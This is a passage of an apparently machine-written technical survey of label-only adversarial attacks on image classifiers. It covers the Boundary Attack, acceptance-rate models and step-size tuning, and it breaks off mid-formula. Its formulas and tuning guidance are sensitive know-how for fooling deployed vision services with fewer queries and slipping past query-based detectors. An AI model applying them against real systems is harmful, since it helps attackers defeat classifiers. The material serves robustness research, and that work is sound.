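# Query-efficient decision-based adversarial attacks: step sizes and distortion reduction

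## Attacks that see only the predicted label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "tiger cat" or "bus". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs. In 2013 researchers reported that a change too small for a person to notice can make these networks return a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and a method for producing one is called an adversarial attack. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) includes a photograph of a bagel that a network labels a piano after a change no viewer would see.

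A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, needs the least information about the classifier. The attacker submits images and learns only the predicted label for each one. Many real systems, such as cloud image services and biometric recognition, return only this label to outsiders (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*). Each submitted image and its returned label make up one query, and much of the research on these attacks aims to reduce the number of queries needed.

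### Images as points in a space

A digital colour image stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel as three numbers. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, often resized to 299 × 299 pixels. An image of that size is a list of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, this list fixes a point in a space with 268,203 dimensions. Making one pixel redder moves the point along one axis, and fading one photograph into another moves it along the straight line between their two points.

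A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one for each label, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. A correctly classified photograph lies inside the region of its own class. An adversarial example is a point close to the photograph but on the wrong side of the boundary, so the distance from the photograph to the nearest part of the boundary is a natural measure of robustness. For a linear classifier the boundary is flat, and the formula for the distance from a point to a plane gives this distance. The boundary of a deep network is curved, so researchers mostly use attacks to estimate it. An attack that finds an adversarial image at distance 5 proves that the boundary is at most 5 away, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better one might have succeeded.

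It is less clear why the boundary lies so close. One explanation is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so tiny changes to each of 268,203 input values add up to a large change in the output. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) presented this alongside several competing explanations in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* and considered the question open.

### What the attacker knows and wants

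Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use:

- Gradient-based attacks need the inside of the model. The gradient gives, for every colour value, how fast the model's error grows as that value rises, and so points out which way to change the image.
- Score-based attacks need the model's confidence in its classes. The attacker nudges the image, watches the scores move, and estimates the gradient from that.
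- Transfer-based attacks compute gradients on a surrogate model, which the attacker fully controls. They rely on the fact that an image made to fool one network often fools another.
- Decision-based attacks need the final label and nothing else.

Researchers classify these attacks differently. Li and colleagues count transfer attacks as decision-based, since the attacked model reveals only labels in both cases. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides hard-label attacks into those that use a surrogate and those that don't.

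An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. "Adversarial" here means only that an image meets the attacker's condition on the label, so a plain photograph of a dog is adversarial if the attacker wants the label "dog". Targeted attacks are harder, partly because ImageNet has many similar classes. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Egyptian and Persian cats, where turning one into the other takes little change and already counts as an untargeted success. On Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, a surrogate-free attack that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025 had an average remaining distance of 3.92 after 10,000 queries in the untargeted setting and 15.37 in the targeted setting.

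*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model, meaning what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data, but does have the original image, which the result should resemble, and at least one real image of the target class. The target-class image is especially important for boundary-style attacks, which start from an image that already has the wanted label and move it toward the original.

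Label-only attacks can also test claims of robustness. Some defences hide the gradient, which stops gradient-based attacks without moving the decision boundary far. Brendel and colleagues tested one such defence, defensive distillation, on a network for the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10. A standard one-step gradient attack failed. Their Boundary Attack, a random walk that uses only labels, still found adversarial images, and these were only about 1.5 times as far from the originals as those found for the undefended network.

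### The problem in symbols

Let x be the original image and x′ a candidate. Let A(x′) equal 1 if the model's label for x′ meets the attacker's condition and 0 if it does not. The attacker then wants to

minimise D(x′, x), subject to A(x′) = 1 and q ≤ Q,

where D is a distance, q is the number of queries made so far and Q is the query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines the budget as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as unsuccessful.

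An equivalent version searches over directions instead of points. For a direction θ leading away from the original image, let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first meets the condition, or infinity if it never does. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest g(θ). Each evaluation of g(θ) takes several queries, because the attacker has to search for the boundary along the ray.

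The distance between the current adversarial image and the original is the distortion. Two measures of it dominate the literature. With rᵢ for the change to colour value i, and n for the number of values, they are

L2 = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) and L∞ = the largest |rᵢ|.

L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, however many values share it. If every value in a 299 × 299 colour image changes by 0.05, one twentieth of the brightness range, the L∞ distance is 0.05 and the L2 distance is 0.05 × √268,203 = 25.89. The L2 distance is much larger because, when each value changes by the same amount, it grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 518 here.

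Any change that stays within 0.05 in L∞ also stays within 25.89 in L2, but the reverse is false. An attacker could stay within the L2 limit by changing about 670 colour values from 0 to 1 and leaving the other 267,500 alone. The L∞ distance would then be 1, the largest possible. In general, L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ √n × L∞, where n is the number of colour values. An L2 limit of 25.89 is thus more permissive than an L∞ limit of 0.05, even though Brunner and colleagues chose it to match that limit so that they could compare their attack with L∞ methods.

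An L2 distance is easier to picture when divided by √n, which gives the root-mean-square change per colour value. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, then multiply by 255, the number of brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so an L2 distance of 25.89 becomes about 13 steps per value. Brendel and colleagues instead report the squared L2 distance divided by n, which is 0.0025 for the same distance.

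### How little one label tells

The attacker treats each label as a yes or a no, so a query gives at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Deep inside a class's region, every small change to the image returns the same label and the attacker learns almost nothing. This is why, as Xu and colleagues explain, hard-label attacks have to work in a narrow zone around the decision boundary. A confidence score, by contrast, shifts a little with almost any change, so two queries are enough to estimate its slope along one direction.

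Reaching that zone takes few queries. The attacker asks for the label of an even blend of the starting image and the original, then keeps halving the stretch in which the label must change. Ten queries narrow the stretch to about a thousandth of its length. But this locates the boundary along only one line, and there are 268,202 further directions at right angles to it, too many for random guessing to be feasible. Liu and colleagues consider an attacker who moves each colour value up or down with equal probability and wants a direction whose cosine to the gradient is at least 0.1 (1 would be perfect alignment, 0 a right angle). For a CIFAR-10 image, with only 3,072 values, their theorem guarantees an even chance of success after roughly 1.5 × 10¹³ guesses, if a constant in the bound equals 1. A normal approximation suggests that far fewer are needed, around 50 million, for a gradient spread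 over many values. At 268,203 values, though, the same approximation gives a number with more than 500 digits.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how many more queries attacks needed at the time when class scores were missing. Their targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, took a median of 11,550 queries with all the class scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with labels alone. The label-only attack needed so many because it had to estimate a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the image many times and checking how often the classifier still returned the target label.

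Those three numbers depend on the algorithms of 2018 as well as the information available to them, and label-only attacks now need far fewer queries. In 2025 tests by Xu and colleagues, their surrogate-free attack reduced the average L2 distance of targeted attacks on Inception-v4 to 7.38 within 20,000 queries, a root-mean-square change of about 0.014 per colour value. The two studies used different success criteria, so their query counts do not give an exact ratio, but 20,000 is less than a hundredth of 2.7 million.

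### Why researchers count queries

Queries cost money and take time. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation service that in 2018 charged $2.40 per thousand predictions beyond a free allowance, so an attack with a million queries cost $2,400. Chen and colleagues mention a commercial limit of 1,800 requests per minute. In a test by Brendel and colleagues, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million predictions per image before it converged, which would take eleven hours at that rate. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations in the same test. Researchers who use these attacks to test a defence also need computing time for all these queries, often for a thousand images at once.

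Long runs of queries are also easy to notice. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes a defence that stores each user's recent queries, converts each image into a short code that is similar for similar-looking images, and flags a new query if its code is too close to those of too many earlier ones. The threshold is set so that the defence would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived in random order. But a surveillance camera also sends long runs of near-identical frames, which could trigger false alarms. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore also checks whether the model's scores over a run of similar queries depend on one another, as they do when each query builds on the answer to the last. In some tests, this system caught every attack sequence, with false alarms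 in at most 6% of cases, compared with 42% for an earlier detector.

Detectors can still miss an attack. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a detector that compares fragments of images, caught none of their attack's queries. Factors other than a small query count can also make an attack harder to notice.

### Two ways to report a result

A hard-label attack that starts from an image with the wanted label already meets the label requirement, so evaluations measure how close it gets to the original image and how many queries that takes. They can report either the distortion reached after a fixed number of queries or how often the attack gets below a fixed distortion.

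Xu and colleagues report the mean L2 distance after 2,000, 4,000 and more queries. Chen and colleagues report the median, which isn't inflated by a few images on which the attack got stuck. The alternative is to report a success rate, the share of images whose distortion falls below a threshold within the query budget. For untargeted attacks, this rate can be converted directly into the classifier's accuracy under attack. If a model classifies 80% of ordinary images correctly and the attack succeeds on 60% of those, its accuracy under attack is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%.

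A success rate means little without its threshold, and on ImageNet the thresholds differ widely:

| Work | Threshold for success | Largest root-mean-square change allowed | Largest change allowed to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | L∞ 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brunner and colleagues | L2 25.89 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, 299 × 299 images | L2 16.4 | 0.032 | 1 |
| Yuan and colleagues | L∞ 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

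Many papers also report the mean or median number of queries until success, a figure that depends on the images included. Yuan and colleagues count only successful attacks. In their targeted tests on CIFAR-10, an older attack, RayS, needed a median of 1,302 queries and their own GuidedRay needed 1,299.5. These medians are nearly equal but describe quite different sets of images, because RayS succeeded on 38.9% of the images and GuidedRay on 81.0%. Yuan and colleagues therefore report the success rate next to the median.

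Mean distortion and success rate can rank two attacks differently. Xu and colleagues compared their surrogate-assisted attack with an older one, Prior-OPT, on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. With two surrogates each and 4,000 queries, the new attack had the lower mean distortion (12.25 against 12.66), while Prior-OPT had the higher success rate (65.6% against 65.1%). The differences are small, about five images in a thousand for the success rate. The rankings can differ because the mean depends on how distorted the worst images are, while the success rate counts only how many images fall under the distortion threshold.

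## The random walk along the decision boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2018, starts from an image that already has the wanted label and moves it toward the original, whereas most earlier attacks start from the original and change it until the label flips. At each step, the attack makes a small random move and queries the model once. If the new image still has the wanted label, the attack continues from there. Otherwise, it returns to the previous image and tries another random move.

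### From the starting image to the boundary

For an untargeted attack, noise usually works as a starting image. Brendel and colleagues draw every colour value at random from the full brightness range, and draw again if the result isn't adversarial. Foolbox, a software library that contains the reference version of the attack, by default blends more and more noise into the original until the label changes. A targeted attack must start from an image of the target class, and the choice of image affects the result.

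In the original paper, the walk begins at the initial adversarial image. Later versions first find the boundary with a binary search, repeatedly halving the straight line between that image and the original, and start the walk from the adversarial end of the last segment. Brunner and colleagues typically need fewer than 10 queries for this search. Chen and colleagues set a much finer tolerance, N^(−3/2) of the line's length for an image with N colour values, which means 26 halvings for a 224 × 224 image. Their HopSkipJumpAttack, unlike a random walk, needs this precision because it estimates a gradient from points around the boundary, and the estimate is valid only very close to the boundary.

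According to Liu and colleagues, attacks without a surrogate now usually follow this search with gradual refinement. *Triangle Attack* (2021) describes a test of repeating the search after every move in a geometric attack. The success rate fell as the number of search queries per move rose, because the added precision did not make up for the extra queries. This is only indirect evidence about a random walk, which chooses its moves differently but faces the same trade-off.

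### One move

After the binary search, the attack can't get any closer to the original image along the straight line, because the next step would cross the boundary. It has to move sideways first, to a point where it can step toward the original image without crossing.

Let x again be the original image, c the current adversarial image and d = ‖x − c‖ the distortion, where the double bars stand for L2 length. Let u = (x − c)/d be the direction from the current image to the original, scaled to length 1. A move then has six stages:

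1. Draw one number from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1) for each colour value. Together they form a random vector g, which favours no direction over any other.
2. Remove the part of g that points along u, and scale the rest to length 1: v = (g − (g·u)u) / ‖g − (g·u)u‖. The orthogonal step is δdv, so its length is a fraction δ of the distortion.
3. Return to the sphere of radius d around the original: s = x + (c + δdv − x)/√(1 + δ²). A straight sideways step leads slightly away from the original, and dividing by √(1 + δ²) cancels this.
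4. Take the source step, a fraction ε of the way to the original: x′ = s + ε(x − s). The new distortion is (1 − ε)d.
5. Query the classifier with x′.
6. If x′ is adversarial, it becomes the new c. Otherwise c stays where it was.

The formulas above follow THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.boundary*, which removes the part along u before scaling. Brendel and colleagues describe the random draw and the projection a little more loosely. Implementations also clip colour values that leave the permitted range, which changes the distances slightly. Brendel and colleagues' full attack queries the sideways step on its own before adding the source step, so one move can take two queries. It uses the results to adapt δ and ε.

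Suppose the distortion is 50, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002. The sideways step then has length 2.5. In a 299 × 299 image, this changes a typical colour value by about 0.005, or a little over one brightness step out of 255. The step also moves the image to a distance of 50.06 from the original, and the return to the sphere brings the distance back to 50. The source step then has length 0.1, which is 1/25 of the sideways step, and reduces the distortion to 49.9.

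### Counting moves and queries

Each accepted move multiplies the distortion by 1 − ε. After k accepted moves it is d₀(1 − ε)^k, so getting from d₀ down to d₁ takes

k = ln(d₀/d₁) / −ln(1 − ε)

accepted moves. To go from 50 to 5, this comes to about 229 moves at ε = 0.01 and about 1,150 at ε = 0.002.

Assuming one query per proposal, the number of queries is the number of accepted moves divided by the acceptance rate. If a quarter of all proposals stay adversarial, the longer source step needs roughly 920 queries and the shorter one roughly 4,600. This fivefold advantage assumes the same acceptance rate for both steps, but the rate depends very strongly on ε.

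### The acceptance rate at a flat boundary

The following model is a simplification and doesn't come from the cited papers. In it, the boundary is flat near the current image, and the image lies exactly on the boundary.

Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing out of the adversarial region, and let θ be the angle between n and u. The original lies straight across the boundary when θ = 0, and the direction to the original is almost parallel to the boundary when θ is close to 90°.

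For small steps, one move shifts the image by about

d[(ε + δ²/2)u + δv].

The ε is the source step, and the δ²/2 comes from the return to the sphere, which also pulls the image toward the original. The new image stays adversarial if this shift doesn't carry it across the boundary, which means that its component along n must not be positive:

(ε + δ²/2) cos θ + δ(v·n) ≤ 0.

The first term is always positive, because moving toward the original means moving toward the boundary. The random term has to outweigh it. Since v is a random direction perpendicular to u, v·n is approximately Z sin θ/√N, where Z is a standard normal variable. The factor 1/√N appears because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Chen and colleagues express the same fact as an inequality, which implies that almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close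 to any given equator.

Solving for Z gives the acceptance rate:

P(accept) ≈ Q(√N (ε/δ + δ/2) cot θ),

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal number exceeds t. Q(0) is 50%, Q(1) is 16%, Q(2) is 2.3% and Q(3) is 0.13%.

In the example above, the nearest point of the boundary might be at distance 1 from the original. This is realistic for ImageNet, since Chen and colleagues cite an average distance of 0.96 for a strong targeted gradient attack. On a flat boundary, cos θ is the nearest distance divided by the current one, here 1/50, so θ is 88.9°. The forward part of the move, 0.1 from the source step and 0.06 from the return to the sphere, brings the image 0.0032 closer to the boundary. The sideways step has length 2.5, but its component perpendicular to the boundary is typically only about 2.5/518 = 0.0048, in either direction. The attack needs a random gain of at least 0.0032, which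 happens in 25% of draws.

With both steps at Foolbox's initial value of 0.01, the same formula gives an acceptance rate of about 1 in 10²⁵. The source step is now five times as long and the sideways step a fifth as long, so the sideways step adds far too little randomness to make up for the forward movement. Brunner and colleagues report a similar effect in practice. When they changed the steps from 0.01 each to a sideways step of 0.05 and a source step of 0.002, more candidates succeeded and the attack got stuck less often.

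Without a source step, ε is 0 and the formula becomes Q(√N (δ/2) cot θ), which approaches 50% as δ shrinks. This agrees with Brendel and colleagues, who expect about half of the sideways steps to stay adversarial when the boundary is roughly flat at that scale.

The formula underestimates the acceptance rate over a long walk, because an accepted move usually ends slightly inside the adversarial region, which leaves room for the next one. If θ and the steps stay constant, the depth inside the region settles into an exponential distribution, and averaging over it gives an acceptance rate of exactly 2Q, twice the value for an image on the boundary. The query counts below include this factor of two.

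### The effect of dimension

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) analyses a classification problem in which nearly every data point has an adversarial example close by. It proves that the chance of a random change of fixed size flipping the label nevertheless falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. In high dimensions, an attack that samples noise around the original image is therefore unlikely to find an adversarial example.

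The Boundary Attack partly avoids the problem by staying at the boundary, where even a tiny random step has a fair chance of ending on either side. But if δ and ε stay fixed while N grows, the acceptance rate still falls exponentially in N, because t is proportional to √N and Q(t) shrinks roughly like e^(−t²/2).

Shorter source steps raise the best possible acceptance rate, but the walk then needs more of them. For any sideways step δ, ε/δ + δ/2 is at least √(2ε), with equality at δ = √(2ε). The best possible acceptance rate for a given source step ε is therefore Q(√(2εN) cot θ). To keep this rate constant when N doubles, the attacker has to halve ε, which doubles the number of accepted moves needed. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to N. This is far better than exponential growth, but a 299 × 299 image has 87 times as many colour values as a 32 × 32 one and, with the same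 angles, needs 87 times as many queries.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this. After 20,000 queries, their targeted runs of the Boundary Attack had reached a median distortion of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 40.92 on ImageNet, both on ResNet-family networks. These are root-mean-square changes of about 3 and 27 brightness steps per colour value, respectively. The two setups differ in more than dimension, such as in the number of classes and the depth of the network, so the comparison can't confirm that the growth is exactly proportional.

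### Slower progress near the original

As the distortion falls, θ falls and cot θ grows. The table describes a walk in a 299 × 299 image, again with a flat boundary whose nearest point is at distance 1. The third column gives the acceptance rate for an image on the boundary when the step sizes are fixed. The last column gives the source step that would hold this rate at 16%, assuming δ is always at its best value.

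| Distortion | θ | Acceptance rate at δ = 0.05, ε = 0.002 | ε for a 16% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.9° | 25% | 0.0047 |
| 20 | 87.1° | 4.6% | 0.00074 |
| 10 | 84.3° | 0.036% | 0.00018 |
| 5 | 78.5° | about 3 in a trillion | 0.000045 |

The angle changes by only a few degrees, but in so many dimensions that is decisive. Under the model, the fixed steps take about 2,000 queries to reduce the distortion from 50 to 20, and then about 70,000 to reduce it from 20 to 10. At a distortion of 5, the walk has effectively stopped.

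If the steps shrink as in the last column, the walk continues, but each accepted move reduces the distance by less. Reducing it from 50 to 5 then takes about 34,000 queries, and reducing it from 5 to 2 takes another 209,000. For a 32 × 32 image, the reduction from 50 to 5 would take about 400 queries.

The slowdown is due to geometry. At θ = 0 the current image is the point on the flat boundary nearest to the original, so no improvement is possible. Close to that point, sideways steps create very little room to move forward, so the walk uses most of its queries on the last small part of the distance. Chen and colleagues use the same angle to measure the convergence of their own attack, which reaches a stationary point when cos θ = 1.

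Real boundaries are curved, so the exact figures are not predictions for a particular network. Brendel and colleagues observe that the boundary typically becomes flatter as the image approaches the original, and that ε must shrink for the attack to make any progress, which fits the table. The flat approximation is less reliable farther from the original. Brunner and colleagues describe adversarial regions as often cone-shaped, with the attack searching for sideways moves that lead deeper into the cone.

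The total has the right order of magnitude. Wiyatno and colleagues, reviewing the attack in 2019, wrote that it may need hundreds of thousands of updates to produce a high-quality adversarial example.

### Results from 2018

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack until it converged and compared it with three attacks that use gradients: FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient; DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary; and the Carlini & Wagner attack, a slower and more thorough optimisation. On ImageNet they used 250 images and three networks. Their scores, converted to the root-mean-square change per colour value, are as follows, in ten-thousandths of the brightness range:

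| Untargeted attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| DeepFool | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Carlini & Wagner | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Boundary Attack | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

On all three networks, the Boundary Attack's adversarial images were closer to the originals than Carlini & Wagner's, but 12 to 24% farther away than DeepFool's. This was surprising for a method that uses only labels. Its advantage over Carlini & Wagner may be partly due to Brendel and colleagues leaving that attack at its default settings. In targeted attacks, Carlini & Wagner did better on all three datasets, with a distance about a quarter smaller on VGG-19.

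A change of 0.00032 is less than a tenth of one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of it away. These distances are useful estimates of how close the boundary is, but an attacker who only wants an inconspicuous image can stop much earlier.

The attack also needed many predictions to converge. On ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million per image over 20 images. Under the same conditions, the Carlini & Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and the same number of gradient computations.

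Producing an image that looks right is a much easier goal. Brendel and colleagues show a targeted example that starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves toward one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person sees only the cat, while the network still returns "Dalmatian". But this is only one pair of images, and larger tests suggest that it went unusually well. When Brunner and colleagues ran the unmodified walk on 1,000 targeted pairs, 25% were below an L2 distance of 25.89 after 10,000 queries and 33% after 15,000. Even at that distance, colour values typically change by 13 brightness steps, which is often visible.

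Untargeted attacks need far fewer queries than targeted ones to produce an image whose changes are hard to notice. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the median untargeted distortion after 20,000 queries was 2.71, or about 2 brightness steps per value.

In the same tests, the median fell only from 87.49 to 82.91 in the targeted setting and from 36.86 to 31.95 in the untargeted one between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Most of the progress came later. Under the flat-boundary model, progress should be fast while the image is still far from the original. The early progress was probably slow because the first steps were too long. With both step sizes at 0.01, nearly every source step fails, and the attack has to shorten ε several times before it moves at all. Brunner and colleagues started with a smaller source step and got better results from the unmodified attack than earlier papers had reported.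 They suggest that their settings or their choice of starting images may be the reason.

Label-only attacks have improved a great deal since then. In the 2025 comparison by Xu and colleagues, Brunner and colleagues' improved Boundary Attack, which uses several kinds of prior knowledge, still had a mean targeted distortion of 15.98 after 20,000 queries on the Swin Transformer, a more recent type of ImageNet classifier. The best attack reached 3.79 without a surrogate.

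### What the walk leaves unused

Xu and colleagues attribute the inefficiency of the early attacks to their reliance on random sampling and their neglect of past queries. A rejected move shows that its direction leads out of the adversarial region, so the opposite direction is likely to lead further into it. After a rejection, the Boundary Attack returns to the old image and draws a new direction without using this information. The rejection affects only the step lengths. At an acceptance rate of 16%, the attack discards the directional information from 84 of every 100 queries.

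Chen and colleagues' HopSkipJumpAttack uses the answers that the Boundary Attack discards. It estimates the direction of the adversarial region by testing many small random changes at the boundary and averaging them, with those that stay adversarial counted as positive and the others as negative. In their targeted ImageNet tests, the median distortion after 20,000 queries was 10.95, compared with 40.92 for the Boundary Attack. Brendel and colleagues had already proposed improving the walk by learning a better distribution of moves for a given model and by letting recent successes and failures influence the next draw.

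## Changing the step length during the attack

A long source step brings the image closer to the original than a short one, but it is more likely to cross the decision boundary, in which case the attack must discard it. In the flat-boundary example from the previous section, a 299 × 299 image has its nearest boundary point at distance 1. At a distortion of 50, with a well-chosen sideways step in both cases, the image has a 7% chance of staying adversarial after a source step of 0.01 and a 26% chance after a source step of 0.002. The longer step succeeds 3.6 times less often but reduces the distortion five times as much when it does, so it makes about 40% more progress per query. At a distortion of 10, the shorter step succeeds about once in 2,000 tries and the longer one about once in ten trillion. An attack with a fixed source step is therefore slow at the beginning if the step is short,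 and gets stuck near the end if it is long.

### The best sideways step for a given source step

In the formula for the acceptance rate, the two step lengths appear only in the sum

f(δ) = ε/δ + δ/2,

and a smaller sum means a higher acceptance rate. The first term falls as δ grows, because a longer sideways step has a better chance of making room for the source step. The second term, which comes from the return to the sphere, rises with δ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

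−ε/δ² + 1/2 = 0, so δ = √(2ε).

This is a minimum because the second derivative, 2ε/δ³, is positive. At the minimum, δ²/2 equals ε, so the source step and the return to the sphere contribute equally to the forward movement.

For ε = 0.002, the best δ is about 0.063. Brunner and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment, which barely changes the acceptance rate. At a distortion of 50, it is 25.0% with their value and 25.6% with the calculated one. For Foolbox's initial source step of 0.01, the best δ is 0.14, fourteen times Foolbox's initial sideways step.

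The formula δ = √(2ε) does not depend on the angle θ or the number of colour values N, so on a flat boundary an attacker who has chosen ε can calculate δ without any queries. A curved boundary may require a shorter sideways step, because a long one can reach a part of the boundary that bends toward the image.

### The best source step

With δ at its best value, progress per query is proportional to ε × Q(t), where t = √(2εN) cot θ. Since ε is proportional to t², progress is greatest where t²Q(t) is largest, at t ≈ 1.19. The acceptance rate is then 11.7% for an image exactly on the boundary and 23.4% over a long walk. The best acceptance rate for random-walk Metropolis sampling in many dimensions is also 23.4%, because it involves the same trade-off between step length and acceptance.

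The next table gives the cost of a wrong source step over a long walk, with δ = √(2ε) in every row.

| Source step compared with the best one | Acceptance rate | Progress per query compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times shorter | 77% | 20% |
| 4 times shorter | 55% | 59% |
| Best | 23% | 100% |
| 4 times longer | 1.7% | 30% |
| 16 times longer | 0.0002% | 0.01% |

An attacker who is unsure of the right step length does better to start with a short one, because steps that are too short waste some queries, while steps that are much too long stop the attack altogether.

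The best source step is about 0.71 tan²θ/N, which on a flat boundary is roughly proportional to the square of the distortion. In the example, as the distortion falls from 50 to 5, the best source step falls by a factor of about 100, from 0.0066 to 0.000063. The best sideways step falls by a factor of only about 10, from 0.115 to 0.011. Because θ is unknown, an attacker can't calculate these values in advance and needs a rule for finding them during the attack.

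### Adjusting the steps to measured success rates

Brendel and colleagues took the idea for their rule from trust-region methods. These methods approximate a complicated function with a simpler one and use the approximation only within a certain distance. They increase that distance while the approximation works well and reduce it when it doesn't. In the Boundary Attack, the approximation is a flat boundary and the distance is the length of the sideways step.

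The attack first queries the sideways step on its own. If far fewer than half of these steps stay adversarial, the boundary is not flat enough at that scale and the attack reduces δ. If about half or more do, it increases δ. After a successful sideways step, the attack adds the source step and queries again. It shortens the source step, ε, if too few of these second queries succeed and lengthens it if too many do. The attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

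Brendel and colleagues justify the 50% target by the flatness of the boundary, but it is also close to the rate that makes the walk fastest. In the flat-boundary model, the walk is fastest when 43% of the sideways steps stay adversarial on their own and 55% of the source steps that follow them succeed. But testing every sideways step separately raises the average number of queries per move from one to 1.43.

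The rule assumes that recent results reflect the boundary near the current image, and that there are enough of them to measure a success rate. THU-ML's version of the attack lengthens the steps when more than 50% of recent trials succeed and shortens them when fewer than 20% do. It calculates these rates from the last 100 sideways trials and the last 30 source trials. A rate measured over 30 trials is typically off by about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

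Brunner and colleagues found the success statistics very noisy in attacks with fewer than 15,000 queries, and the adjustment made their results worse. They give no figures for this. Small samples were probably only part of the problem. In the flat-boundary model, a well-adjusted walk at a distortion of 50 makes about 23 successful moves in 100 queries, which reduces the distortion by 14% and the best source step by 27%. By the time the attack has collected 100 results, most of them come from earlier positions, where the best step was larger.

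The starting values make the early stage even slower. Foolbox changes the step lengths by a factor of 1.5 at a time. At a distortion of 50, with δ still at its initial 0.01, ε needs six reductions to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0009, where a third of the moves in a long walk succeed. Foolbox also updates its statistics only at every tenth step. If each update adds one result, a window of 30 results takes at least 300 steps to fill, and filling it six times takes at least 1,800.

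This matters less in a long attack, which the rule seems designed for. An older version of Foolbox, documented in *Decision-based attacks*, allows 5,000 iterations with up to 25 random directions each, for up to 125,000 proposals. The current version allows 25,000 steps and stops early if ε falls below 10⁻⁷. In the flat-boundary example, the best source step reaches that value at a distortion of 1.02, which is 2% above the smallest possible. Brunner and colleagues also thought the rule was better suited to reaching tiny distortions than to saving queries.

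THU-ML's published code does not apply the rule. It checks the two lists of recent results after each move but never adds anything to them, so the steps never change. The sideways step stays at 0.5 of the distortion and the source step at 0.01, although the best sideways step for that source step would be 0.14. A study that used this code as its baseline would compare its own attack with a badly tuned walk.

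### Shortening the steps after failures

Brunner and colleagues replaced the success statistics with a count of consecutive failures, as they explain in their supplement. The attack starts with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.002 and reduces both steps toward zero as the count rises. After a success, or after 50 failures in a row, it returns both to their original lengths.

This rule reacts within a few queries and needs no estimate of a success rate. It assumes that the original lengths are right most of the time and that a run of failures has a local cause. This is reasonable early in an attack, because at a distortion of 50 a source step of 0.002 makes about two thirds of the best possible progress.

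Brunner and colleagues report that after 10,000 or more queries, their attack reset to long steps too often. In the flat-boundary example, steps that long almost never succeed once the distortion is down to 10, so the first queries after each reset are nearly always wasted.

A second problem arises if the two steps shrink in the same proportion, though Brunner and colleagues don't specify whether they do. The ratio ε/δ then stays at 0.04, and the sum that determines the acceptance rate can't fall below this ratio. From a point on the boundary, even the smallest steps would succeed at most 34% of the time at a distortion of 50, 1.9% at a distortion of 10 and about once in 85,000 tries at a distortion of 5. To raise the acceptance rate further, the attack has to shorten the source step proportionally more than the sideways step. The relation δ = √(2ε) does this, because it halves δ when ε falls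 to a quarter of its value. Brendel and colleagues' rule can also do this, because it adjusts the two steps separately.

The resets after 50 failures give a rough idea of how often the walk got stuck. Brunner and colleagues saw them often in the unmodified attack and very rarely when they replaced independent noise with smooth, large-scale patterns. The chance of 50 failures in a row is about 1 in 6,000 at an acceptance rate of 16%, but 36% at a rate of 2%. Frequent resets therefore suggest that the acceptance rate of the unmodified walk had fallen to a few per cent, even with the shortened steps.

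### Shortening the steps after successes

Shi, Han and Tian, in *Polishing Decision-based Adversarial Noise with a Customized Sampling*, introduced an attack called Customized Adversarial Boundary (CAB), which shortens both steps by 1% after every success. After s successes the steps are

δₛ = δ₀ × 0.99ˢ and εₛ = ε₀ × 0.99ˢ,

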